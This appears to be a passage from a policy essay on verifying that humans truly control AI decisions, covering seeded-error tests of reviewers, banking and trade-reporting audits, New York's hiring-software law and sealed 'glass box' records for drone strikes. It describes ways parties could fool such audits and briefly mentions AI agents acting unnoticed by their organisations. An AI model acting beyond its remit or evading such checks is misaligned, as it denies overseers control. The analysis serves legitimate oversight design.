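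The Omnibus, the European Union's amending regulation, applies the rules to other systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. It also weakened companies' general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently. Companies now only have to take measures that support such understanding.

Military negotiators could borrow wording from the EU's AI Act, but the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the provision quoted on Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law. The Act's enforcement would also be hard to copy. For the AI systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can order a company to preserve data and explain how a system works, and it can inspect business premises. Two rival states would have to grant each other such powers by treaty.

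### Checklists and empirical tests

A regulator could check compliance with Article 14 by turning each duty into a question. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of what an auditor might ask, such as whether someone has told the reviewer about automation bias, whether the reviewer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button.

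Such a checklist is cheap, and auditors already know how to use one. But a company could satisfy all three items by giving reviewers an afternoon of training and a button they never press. Adding detailed requirements about skills, shift lengths and working conditions would not necessarily show whether reviewers catch mistakes. Langer and colleagues also say it is unclear how often auditors should repeat the check, or whether they should do it only when there are signs of a violation.

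Researchers could instead test reviewers' performance by watching them supervise an AI system for a set period and measuring whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions that warrant it. Researchers could also compare working arrangements, for example by giving one group of reviewers the AI's explanation and another only its recommendation.

Such tests would produce better evidence, but Langer and colleagues note that they require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that results from one setting may not hold in another. For example, supervising a self-driving car takes sustained attention, while judging a loan application may take ethical reasoning. A change of software or staff might also make an old result unreliable, so regulators would have to decide how many changes to allow before requiring a new test.

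Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist, followed by an empirical test if the result is unclear. That may suit a regulator with limited staff. When the parties are rivals, a perfect checklist result should also lead to a test, because a party whose human review is only nominal has a strong reason to keep its paperwork in order. A failed item, such as reviewers having no way to refuse the AI's output, could count as a violation without further study.

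The call for evidence of performance draws on Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green objects to policies that rely on people to correct algorithms when there is no evidence that people can do so. He proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency has to justify and evaluate its use of an algorithm, then submit it for democratic review and approval. No democratic body stands above two rival states, but they could still agree that, before using an AI system for covered decisions, A must present evidence that its reviewers can catch the system's errors.

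The parties should also agree on the standard before anyone collects results. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always defend its choice afterwards as the best one possible. European and international standards bodies are working on such standards. For the two rivals with 10,000 decisions a month, a usable standard might require reviewers to catch at least half of a specified class of errors while rejecting no more than 2 per cent of correct recommendations.

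### Why override rates mislead

How often reviewers override the AI depends on the quality of the AI as well as on the reviewers' attention, so counting overrides is not a substitute for the test.

Suppose the AI errs in 2 per cent of cases. An attentive reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the correct outputs. The override rate is then

(0.02 × 0.60) + (0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0218, or about 2.2 per cent.

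Of A's 10,000 monthly decisions, this means 218 overrides, of which 120 correct an error and 98 introduce one. The next table shows what happens if the AI improves while the reviewer stays just as attentive.

| AI error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Total overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 98 | 218 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 12 | about 100 | about 112 |
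| 0.02% | 2 | about 1 | about 100 | about 101 |

With the best of these AI systems, almost every override is a mistake. If the reviewer also became better at recognising correct outputs and wrongly rejected only 0.1 per cent of them, total overrides would fall to about 11 in 10,000 decisions, and most would still be wrong. A nominal reviewer who approved everything would make no overrides, so the gap between excellent supervision and no supervision would be about one override in every 900 decisions.

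A minimum override rate would make matters worse. If the agreement required 2 per cent, A could have a program reject 218 of 10,000 cases at random. If the AI erred in 2 per cent of cases, those rejections would catch about four of the 200 errors. The attentive reviewer would catch 120 with the same override rate.

B could learn more by examining whether the overrides were justified. In the first row of the table, 55 per cent of the attentive reviewer's overrides correct an error, compared with 2 per cent of the random ones. But someone would need to establish the right answer in each case, which may take months or be impossible. The method also weakens as the AI improves, because there are too few errors to distinguish an attentive reviewer from one who overrides at random and gets lucky.

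### Planting errors

In a seeded-error test, the tester plants known wrong AI outputs among the real ones and counts how many the reviewer catches. The tester chooses how many errors to plant, so there can be enough to test the reviewer even if the AI rarely makes mistakes itself.

A test at a bank might run as follows.

1. A and B agree on the kinds of error to plant, such as a payment that the AI attributes to the wrong customer.
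2. The testers prepare 50 cases in which the file contains enough evidence to find the error.
3. They mix these cases into the normal work of randomly chosen reviewers over several months.
4. A safeguard blocks the account closure if a reviewer approves a planted error.
5. The testers count the errors caught and compare them with the reviewers' overrides of correct outputs.

An attentive reviewer with a 60 per cent catch rate would find about 30 of the 50 errors, and usually between 23 and 37. A nominal reviewer with a 5 per cent catch rate would usually find two or three, and would find more than six only about 1 per cent of the time. With a pass mark of 15, the chance of confusing the two would be less than one in 10,000. A test with 50 errors is less reliable for finer distinctions. If the pass mark were 25, a mediocre reviewer with a 40 per cent catch rate would pass about one time in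 ten.

The last step matters because a reviewer could catch 30 planted errors by rejecting 60 per cent of all cases at random. The attentive reviewer rejects 60 per cent of the wrong outputs but only 1 per cent of the correct ones, and the difference between those rates is the evidence that the reviewer is exercising judgment.

Reviewers may score low because they deferred to the AI (automation bias) or because the cases were too hard for them. To find out which, the testers could give similar reviewers the same 50 files without any AI recommendation. If that group decided 40 correctly and the group with the AI's wrong recommendations decided only 25 correctly, the recommendations would have lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. If both groups decided 25 correctly, the reviewers would need better training or better information, and warnings about automation bias would do little to help.

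This comparison also tests more than the awareness that Article 14 mentions, because a reviewer may know what automation bias is and still give in to it at the end of a long shift. Langer and colleagues list automation bias among the psychological factors that are hard to turn into a testable standard. Two parties could at least write a limit on the measured fall in accuracy into an agreement, although they would still have to decide how large a fall to accept.

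An organisation might reduce the bias by having reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the AI's recommendation. B could then check how often reviewers changed their decisions afterwards and whether the evidence justified the changes. This takes longer, and a reviewer in a hurry could enter a careless first answer and then rely on the AI's. Planting errors in the AI's recommendations would help to expose this, because such a reviewer would tend to switch to the wrong recommendation.

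### Where seeded-error tests fail

Reviewers may pay more attention when they expect a test. A team that normally approves everything could work carefully for the one week when inspectors are present. Spreading 50 planted errors across a year, about one a week, makes that care harder to sustain, but B then waits a year for a full result. Planted errors may also become easier to spot as the AI improves. If the AI makes 200 real errors during the test, the 50 planted ones are a fifth of the total. If it makes only two, nearly every error reviewers encounter is a test, and they may learn to recognise the testers' style.

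A could also cheat. Its managers might warn the reviewers, assign the planted cases to their best people, or use another AI model to search for files that look artificial. If B selected the reviewers at random, it would be harder for A to steer cases to its best people. Warnings are hard to prevent as long as A's own staff insert the cases.

The choice of errors can decide the test's result. A would prefer obvious mistakes, such as a recommendation that names the wrong country, while B might choose errors so subtle that even a competent officer would miss them. The parties could use mistakes the AI has actually made, but they know only about the ones someone discovered, so the sample would lean towards errors that are easier to find.

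Planted errors can also do harm. Even the attentive reviewer misses about 20 of the 50, and each miss would wrongly close an account if the safeguard failed. The safeguard has to recognise the planted cases, so anyone with access to it could tell the reviewers which cases are planted. In a live military operation, a false target could draw attention away from a real threat, and a failed safeguard could kill people. Armies would probably have to limit such tests to exercises.

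However, exercises measure what officers can do when they know someone is watching, which may differ from what they do on an ordinary night. A good result would establish that officers are competent and perhaps that they have adequate information, but it would provide little evidence of how attentive they are day to day.

Rivals may refuse to admit test cases at all. An adversary allowed to insert false information into an army's command system could use the same route for sabotage, and the officers' responses would reveal what they look for. The inspected side, A, could instead run the test itself and give the other side, B, only the results. Before the test, A could send B a hash of the list of planted cases, so that A could not secretly drop the cases its reviewers missed. B would still have to trust that no one had shown the reviewers the list.

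Some decisions have no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues raise this problem for fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Two competent officers might disagree about whether the military value of a strike justifies the civilian deaths they expect. B could not plant a judgment on that question that A would accept as wrong, but it could plant an error in the evidence for the recommendation, such as an outdated photograph or an incorrect number of residents, and see whether the officer notices.

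## Auditing decision records in firms and agencies

A seeded-error test measures how well reviewers handle the cases they receive, but it cannot detect decisions that software made without sending them to a reviewer. To find such decisions, a verifier has to establish from the organisation's records who or what made each one. EU financial regulators have required trading firms to report this since 2018. New York City has tried a looser approach with software that helps employers choose whom to hire.

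### From the written policy to the closed account

An auditor might examine a bank that has promised to have a named officer make every decision to close a customer's account.

1. List the covered decisions, and every person and program able to carry one out.
2. Trace a sample of decisions back to whoever or whatever made them.
3. Check that human review took place in those cases and was not merely written into a policy.
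4. Reconcile the decision records with what happened to customers' accounts.

The auditor should start the list from outcomes, such as closed accounts, and can ask A's engineers which logins have permission to close one. These logins may be used by an officer's screen, an overnight program that clears dormant accounts, and a contractor's tool that the compliance department had forgotten. A list that starts from A's own register of AI systems will omit anything A regards as an ordinary program. Cigna's PxDx might have been missed in this way.

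To trace an account closure, the auditor finds the login that issued the command, the recommendation on the screen at the time and the version of the software that wrote it. If the login belongs to a program, there should be an earlier human approval for that account. If it belongs to an officer, the auditor can use payroll records to check roughly whether officers had time to review the decisions. Three full-time officers work about 480 hours a month in total, so if the records attribute 10,000 decisions a month to them, they spent an average of less than three minutes on each. The auditor can also look for closures logged under officers who were on leave.

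For the third step, a commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, distinguishes three things that organisations call a "control". The stated control is the rule in the policy. The operating control is whatever makes the rule work, such as software that blocks the closure of an account until an officer approves it. Evidence of operation includes approvals, overrides, permission records and version histories. An auditor could test the operating control directly by trying to close a dummy account without approval in a copy of the system.

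The commentary also lists eight elements to check: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. Trigger and timing are easy to overlook. If A requires review only for "high-risk" closures, reviewers see only the closures A has flagged, so the auditor should also sample the unflagged ones. Timing matters most with AI agents. An officer who approves a plan to "clear dormant accounts" on Monday may never see the 300 closures the agent carries out by Friday. Even a complete approval record does not show whether the officer judged the case, so the auditor also needs the tests of reviewers described earlier.

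### Naming the trader or the algorithm

MiFID II, the EU's law on securities markets, and its companion regulation MiFIR require investment firms to report their trades to national regulators. *MiFIR Art.26 Transaction Data DQEF* (2025), the European Securities and Markets Authority's plan for checking these reports, explains that they were meant mainly for detecting market abuse. Either a trader or an algorithm may be responsible for abuse, so regulators want to know which one acted. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) sets out how firms must identify the trader or algorithm, using two fields in each report.

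- **Field 57** identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision. The firm fills it in when it trades for itself or when a client has given it discretion to choose investments.
- **Field 59** identifies the person or algorithm that settled how to carry out the trade, for example on which exchange. If the client or someone else outside the firm settled this, the firm enters the code "NORE".

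The firm identifies a person by a nationality code and an official number, such as a passport number. It identifies each algorithm by a code, which must be unique to one set of program code or one trading strategy, and it must use that code consistently. Two rivals could copy this system to count how many decisions each version of a program made.

Many trades involve both a person and an algorithm. For execution, the regulation requires the firm to name whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria the firm set in advance. Its article on investment decisions applies a similar rule to decisions made by several people but does not explicitly address those made by a person and an algorithm together. ESMA's *Guidelines MiFID II transaction reporting* (2016) partly address this omission. They direct firms to enter the algorithm's code in field 57 when the algorithm is primarily responsible.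 The EU's later rules for crypto-asset firms, reproduced in Springlex's *RTS on record keeping* (2025), explicitly mention investment decisions that involve both.

These rules let the firm decide for itself who or what was responsible. Under the guidelines, the firm determines primary responsibility for execution "in accordance with its governance model". The guidelines define an algorithm as a system that executes transactions automatically without human intervention. When a client follows a firm's recommendation, they treat the client as the decision-maker, because the firm only gave advice. If a firm reasoned the same way about software, it would name a trader who accepted every recommendation from a program as the decision-maker in field 57.

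An agreement on delegation would therefore need to require more than the two fields. At a minimum, each record should include what the software recommended, when the officer saw it and what the officer chose. B could then see that an officer had accepted 9,990 of 10,000 recommendations and decide whether to test that officer.

### How accurate the trade reports are

MiFIR reporting shows that record-keeping of this kind is possible on a large scale. ESMA's *Report on quality and use of data 2025* (2026) puts the number of reported transactions in 2025 at about 9.2 billion, up from 7.7 billion in 2024. About 6,800 firms executed them, according to ESMA's presentation of the results, *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026).

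When two reporting firms trade with each other, both must report the trade, and ESMA can compare their versions. In 2025 it found that the main disagreements were in three fields.

| Field | What went wrong | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange's code for the trade | One side dropped the zeros at the start | Different formatting |
| Time | Most gaps were either under seven seconds or about an hour | Network delays, or clocks set wrongly |
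| Quantity | The two sides reported different amounts | Perhaps local reporting practice, since two countries accounted for most cases |

None of these causes involves deception. An auditor who compared A's decision records with another set of records would probably find many similar errors, and would have to clear them up before the suspicious cases stood out. Clearing up such errors can work. After ESMA and national regulators pursued the exchanges and firms behind the largest gaps in one comparison of trading volumes, agreement between the two data sources rose from 90 to 99 per cent.

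In 2024, national regulators imposed no sanctions under Article 26 of MiFIR, which requires these reports, though they imposed 35 sanctions and other measures under two neighbouring articles on publishing trades. Regulators may have obtained corrections without needing fines, or they may have been lenient.

Comparing the two firms' reports of a trade cannot confirm fields 57 and 59, because each firm knows the trade's price, quantity and time but not who or what decided on it at the other firm. Some evidence also suggests that firms and exchanges find these fields hard to fill in correctly. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which runs its own version of the regime, proposed that exchanges stop reporting decision-makers' personal details in the reports they file for some members. JD Supra's *Improving UK Transaction Reporting* lists frequent errors as one of the reasons.

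Correcting old records is expensive too. The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) shortens the default period for correcting past reports from five years to three, which the regulator expects to cut resubmissions by a third. Parties to an agreement on delegation would need to set a similar limit, which should be long enough to cover disputes that surface years after the decision.

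### The completeness problem

Firms covered by MiFIR also have to look for trades they failed to report. They must regularly compare their trading desks' records with samples from the regulator, and their reports must together account for every change in what they and their clients hold. The second rule matters most here because it tests the reports against holdings rather than against other reports.

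Without such a test, an auditor faces the completeness problem: some decisions may have no record. A, for example, closed 12,000 accounts but recorded only 10,000 decisions. Sampling those records will never reveal the 2,000 missing ones, however large the sample. If the auditor samples the closed accounts instead and looks for the matching records, each account has a one-in-six chance of having none. A sample of 25 accounts then has about a 99 per cent chance of exposing at least one missing record.

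As with inference transcripts, detecting smaller gaps requires much larger samples. If A left out only 20 decisions, the auditor would need to check around 1,400 closed accounts for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. It would be better to match every closure to the decision records by computer and investigate any without a match.

Both methods need a list of closures that A could not edit. Banks report account numbers to other bodies, such as deposit insurers and tax authorities, and the auditor can use those figures. If A had 2,000,000 accounts at the start of the month, opened 15,000 and ended with 1,999,000, it must have closed 16,000. A's records might show that officers decided 10,000 of these closures and customers requested 4,000, which would leave 2,000 unexplained. A could try to hide those by recording them as customer requests, but the auditor could phone some of the customers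 to check.

An outside list can help even if it is incomplete. For example, an ombudsman might know of 600 closures from complaints, 500 of which appear in A's records. If complaints are equally likely whether or not A kept a record, A has recorded about five sixths of all its closures, and its 10,000 records imply a true total of about 12,000. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate would be too high if customers complained more often about unrecorded closures, perhaps because no officer had caught the mistakes.

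The same approach works for other decisions, provided that someone outside the organisation notices the outcome.

| Decision | Independent ledger | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Close a bank account | Deposit insurer's figures, customers' complaints | Closures recorded as customers' requests |
| Suspend a benefit | The treasury's record of payments | Claims that software delays indefinitely |
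| Dismiss a worker | Tax and social security records | Workers whom managers push to resign |
| Place an order | Suppliers' invoices | Offers that software discarded |
| Reject a job applicant | The job site's list of applications | People who never saw the advertisement |

Decisions not to act are the hardest to count. A supplier that software rules out sends no invoice, and the 4,988 possible targets discarded by software in the earlier example left no trace outside the army's own system. If an agreement covers such decisions, the parties would have to record every option before the software removes any.

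Independent ledgers also do not show who made a decision. The deposit insurer can confirm that an account was closed, but not whether an officer opened the file. Matching records against the ledgers therefore shows B whether all decisions are on record, but the auditor still has to examine how A made them.

### Letting employers decide whether the law applies

A ledger also has little value if each party may choose which decisions belong in it. New York City's Local Law 144 came close to allowing this. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain software in hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the software.

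For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acting as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 per cent).

The students could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. An employer without a published audit might use no such software, not know about the law, have decided that the law did not cover its software, or have completed an audit and kept the results private. The study calls it "null compliance" when outsiders find no evidence of compliance but cannot establish a violation.

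The problem came from the definition of covered software. City rules apply when an employer relies only on the software's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit.

An employer might weight the software's score at 40 per cent and experience and references at 30 per cent each. The score has the largest weight, so the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 33 per cent for the score, 34 for experience and 33 for references, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion. But if most applicants have similar experience and references, the score still determines who gets an interview.

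Publishing could also be riskier than staying silent. The study puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published audit might help someone bring a much larger discrimination case. Employers with poor results therefore had a good reason not to publish them. This may help explain why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the software selected the less favoured group at more than four fifths of the rate of the most favoured one.

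In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

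The department also relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Applicants who did get through would rarely have known whether the law covered the software that rejected them. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate.

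Two rivals, A and B, could avoid null compliance by requiring a declaration for every kind of covered decision, whether or not software plays a part. If A used no software to close accounts, it would have to declare that. Failing to declare would then be a violation, and a false declaration would be a more serious one. A would also have to list the software it considered exempt and explain why, so that B could dispute the exemption.

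### AI Act logs and the White House Accord

The EU's AI Act will give auditors more records to examine. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers. A company that builds a system only for its own use counts as a provider, according to the National Law Review. These duties take effect on the same postponed dates as the rules on human oversight.

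An AI system's log, like an inference transcript, can be complete and still leave out an account closure that a separate program carried out. The auditor would have to join the AI system's log to the bank's logs, using an account number or another code that appears in both. Even a log kept in good faith can be wrong, since several organisations discovered in 2026 that their AI agents had done things the organisations had neither intended nor noticed at the time.

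The EU AI Act's maximum fines are €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking most high-risk rules, but only €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. An agreement between rivals should probably penalise false records more heavily than the violations themselves. One party can respond to a violation that the other admits, but a false record may hide the violation until it is too late to respond.

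In the United States, the nearest equivalent for the largest AI developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A second commentary on Mondaq describes its four layers:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
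- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the auditors' reports.

The Accord has no legal force and sets no penalties, and no government agency supervises it. It does not specify what auditors must test or what qualifications they need, and companies do not have to publish the results. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor. The text leaves open whether these steps could later become law.

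The audited controls concern dangerous capabilities and models that break into computer systems, so a company could pass every audit while its AI agents made most of its research decisions. If the companies agreed to expand the audit, an outside auditor who already had access to their systems could also check who approved those decisions. For rivals worried about automated AI research, that would be easier than creating a new inspectorate.

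### When the audited party is a rival

Everything above assumes some authority over the audited party. A financial regulator can demand a firm's records, obtain its counterparty's report and order corrections. Two banks in the same country could reproduce much of this by contract, with a shared auditor and a court to enforce access. Between governments, access depends on the treaty, which should grant access to engineers and test systems as well as records.

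Independent records are also harder to find. If A is a government, it may control the deposit insurer, the tax authority and the treasury as well as the agency that makes the decisions. It could then alter all their records to match. B needs records that A does not control, such as foreign banks' payment records or B's own count of strikes on its territory. Neither would cover everything A did, but B could use them like the ombudsman's complaints and check what share of the known cases appears in A's records. A would not know in advance which cases B had seen, so omitting any would be risky.

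B's auditors could also spy on A, so A might let them see the times, logins and approvals but not the targets or customers, or might accept one of the methods for reading records confidentially. A could also prepare for the visit, so B should again draw its sample only after A has sent hashes of its records.

Rivals also find it harder to forgive mistakes. ESMA can treat a mismatch as a data problem and wait for a correction, but B has to consider that A may have planned it. If A's records matched the outside ledgers as closely as ESMA's two sources of trading volumes eventually did, 1 per cent of A's 10,000 monthly decisions, or 100, would remain unexplained. The parties would need to agree beforehand how many mismatches they will tolerate, whether to set a lower limit for the decisions that could do the most damage, and how quickly each side must explain its mismatches.

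## Checking after an attack that a human ordered it

An auditor can test a bank's controls by trying to close a dummy account without approval. A similar test on an armed drone would show little, because the owner could load different software the next day. For this reason, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed checking attacks after they happen. The paper was written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want a ban on autonomous weapons. Under its plan, armies would seal a record of each attack at the time, and an international body could later ask to see it.

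### The same drone in both roles

Around 40 countries own armed drones (Altmann, *Verification Is Possible*, 2024). A human operator usually watches the drone's video from a distance and decides what to attack, while an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without that decision. Both can use the same airframe, camera and missile. Autonomy may be only a setting on a drone that people otherwise fly by remote control (Kallenborn, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, 2025).

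A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, since inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban because many countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon. Compliance with a narrower rule, which allows remote control but requires a human to order each attack, depends on the software, which armies would probably refuse to let inspectors read.

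Inspectors might still discover a secret programme during development. Gubrud and Altmann expect powerful autonomous weapons, such as swarms that attack an enemy's major weapon systems, to need extensive testing that would be hard to conceal. Simple autonomous weapons need much less testing. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Watching test ranges is therefore more likely to reveal a complex swarm than a small drone that attacks whatever moves in a field.

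### Sealing the record

In the scheme, the operator's console and the drone each have a recorder that stores hashes and times. Gubrud and Altmann call this recorder a "glass box" rather than a black box because its hardware and software would be open to examination.

1. A's console stores the video and other data that the operator saw, the commands, and a second video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also stores codes for the operator and the responsible commander. The record runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the command to attack.
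2. The drone fires. Its glass box stores the time, along with a hash of the drone's own data.
3. The console's glass box stores a hash of the console's record and the time of the command. Together these form a "use-of-force identifier".
4. The console immediately sends the identifier to the drone, which stores it too.
5. A keeps the full records. Inspectors from the treaty body visit periodically, check that the glass boxes work, and copy the hashes and times.
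6. Months later, the treaty body asks A for the full record of a particular attack, computes its hash again and compares the two.

The console's recorded time must be earlier than the drone's, because a command cannot cause a shot that has already happened. A command issued at 14:02:07 could have caused a shot at 14:02:08, but a drone that fired at 14:02:06 did not wait for the command. The identifier stored on the drone also shows that it was in contact with that console around the time of the attack. Comparing the times only works if the two clocks agree closely. Many of the mismatches that ESMA found in trade reports were gaps of up to seven seconds, which would be enough to reverse the recorded order of the command and the shot.

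Gubrud and Altmann say a thief who broke into the treaty body's database would find only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but the times would show how many attacks A carried out and when. That matters little if inspectors collect the data months afterwards, but more under Altmann's alternative, in which the treaty body downloads the codes more often over a secure channel.

Altmann expects the treaty body to wait several months, though probably not much longer than a year, before it requests a full record, so that the contents no longer affect the fighting. He sees no great technical or financial obstacle, since armies already routinely record their remote attacks and the necessary software is widely used. A drawback of the delay is that a short war could end before anyone checks how a state fought it.

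### How many records to request

The treaty body could challenge particular attacks, for example those in which a drone reacted too quickly for a human to have decided, or it could choose attacks at random. Altmann does not say how many it should choose, but the calculation is simple. If a share *f* of A's attacks were autonomous, a randomly chosen record has a probability of 1 − *f* of showing an attack that a human ordered. The probability that all *n* records in a sample do so is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one autonomous attack is therefore

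1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of the attacks were autonomous, 59 records would give a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 per cent.

| Share of attacks that were autonomous | Records needed for a 95% chance of drawing one | Chance of drawing one in 59 records |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6% |

The formula applies when the sample is a small part of the total, so 59 records are enough whether A carried out 2,000 attacks or 20,000. Fewer are needed when the total is small. If A carried out only 100 attacks and five were autonomous, 45 records would give the same chance.

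The formula gives only the chance that the sample includes an autonomous attack, which the treaty body must still recognise. If A could disguise its records well enough to fool the examiners half the time, the chance of catching A with 59 records would fall from 95 to 78 per cent, and the treaty body would need 119 records to bring it back to 95 per cent.

### How a party could get around the scheme

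Random sampling covers only the attacks that left an identifier. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, but A could keep some drones off the register, which is the completeness problem again. A's opponent, B, could compare the treaty body's list with its own count of drone strikes. That count would be rough, since B could mistake artillery damage for a drone strike or blame A for another army's attack.

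Kallenborn suggests that investigators examine downed drones for flight logs, images and components. A drone with no means of receiving remote commands very probably operated autonomously, while one without a specialised AI chip probably could not have. Under a treaty that required glass boxes, a wreck without one would be suspicious in itself. But military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and investigators know less about their normal software than about that of commercial models.

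Allegations are hard to settle without records. In March 2021, a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. According to Kallenborn, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it. A sealed record of the attack would have given investigators evidence to check.

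Jamming can make a lawful attack look unlawful. The console can send the identifier only after it has recorded the command, so an enemy could cut the link after the drone receives the command but before it receives the identifier. The drone would then fire without storing an identifier, just as an autonomous drone would. The console's record would still show a command at the right time, but A would lose the evidence that the console and drone were in contact. The parties could require the drone to wait for a short confirmation code before firing, though this would add some delay. Jamming also makes cheating more tempting, because a drone that needs no link can keep fighting when the enemy jams communications.

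Many drones explode on the target, which destroys the glass box on board. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before they strike, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This would weaken the scheme considerably, because A's control station would then produce all the evidence. Such drones would not be rare. Kallenborn reports that Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones, and that both need so many because of heavy losses. A glass box's cost may be negligible for a large reusable aircraft, as Altmann says, but it would be harder to ignore on a cheap drone that flies once.

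A could also refuse to hand over its records. The treaty body would know that a record was missing, because it would already hold the hash, but it could not reconstruct the contents. If 5 per cent of attacks were autonomous, a sample of 59 would contain about three of them. A could supply the other 56 records and blame a damaged disk for the missing ones. A treaty that tolerated the loss of one record in 20 would let A pass. The parties could agree to count an unexplained gap as an autonomous attack. They could also require A to deposit encrypted copies with the treaty body while keeping the key itself, so that A could no longer blame a damaged disk.

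Exemptions for defensive systems would open another gap. Both versions of the proposal allow automatic systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles when people would react too slowly. Gubrud and Altmann would permit these only under human supervision and never against people. A state might describe an ordinary attack as defence, so the treaty body would also need records showing what these systems fired at.

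### What a recording shows about judgment

The scheme is weakest against an operator who presses the button whenever software picks a target. Each record would match its hash, and each command would come before the shot. The treaty body could examine all of A's attacks and find that a human had ordered every one.

Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent this with standards for commanders and operators. The commander must have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire. The operator must refuse to use a system that does not give them firm control over the choice of target. The controls might also require two unmistakable actions, one to select the target and one to attack. This would prevent some accidents, but an operator could perform both actions in two seconds without thinking.

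The standard for commanders excludes even the "preprocessing of raw data", but a modern drone's software may sharpen, stabilise or combine images before anyone sees them. So the parties would probably have to list which kinds of processing they allow, such as enlarging an image, and which they forbid, such as drawing a red box around a supposed enemy.

The recordings would at least allow a better check than a signature, because experts could watch the video from the 59 sampled attacks and judge whether the operator had enough time and information to identify the target. But the recording starts just before the operator selects the target, so an operator who had watched a building for an hour could look the same as one who had first seen it ten seconds earlier. A longer recording would distinguish the two, but would also reveal more about how A gathers intelligence.

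A could also falsify a recording by having a program issue the commands while the console records old footage of an operator's hands. The glass box seals the record within moments, so A would need to have the fake footage ready before the attack, and the footage would have to fit what happened. Physical keys for the operator and commander would add evidence, but they would not show who was holding them. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and engineers still need to develop and test the glass boxes.

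### "Currently technically unverifiable"

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government until 2021, concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable" and recommended looking for technical means to change this. Altmann agrees that inspectors can't establish in advance that a weapon is unable to attack autonomously, but argues that a treaty can instead require a human to control each attack, and that the glass box scheme can check this afterwards "with an adequate degree of certainty".

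The commission's verdict still holds for weapons' capabilities. Altmann offers a plausible way to check how armies used them, but calling it "adequate" goes too far, because nobody had tested the design when he wrote. The scheme looks strongest for large, reusable drones that return to base with their glass boxes, and much weaker for cheap drones that explode on impact. For either kind, it cannot by itself rule out that human review was only nominal.

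This disagreement could affect whether a treaty is possible. The US Senate has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, and doubts about verification were prominent in the debate before it rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used such doubts as a pretext for opposing arms control. States do observe some rules without verification, and Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on blinding lasers and expanding "dumdum" bullets. But an army loses little by giving up those weapons, whereas it might expect autonomous weapons to win battles.

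### Nuclear weapons

A check made months after an attack can deter violations only if someone will still be able to respond, and after a nuclear attack there may be no one who can. Sampling does not help either, because a state that has launched no nuclear weapons has no launch records to examine.

This limits what anyone can verify about the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Their statement declared a principle but provided no means of checking it. Evidence would have to be gathered before any launch, for example from written procedures, exercises, or a launch circuit that only a person turning a key can complete. Such evidence would expose some of a state's most valuable secrets, including how quickly its leaders can respond to an attack. Even with this evidence, human control could be nominal if an AI system produced both the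 warning of an attack and the recommended response.

### The UN talks

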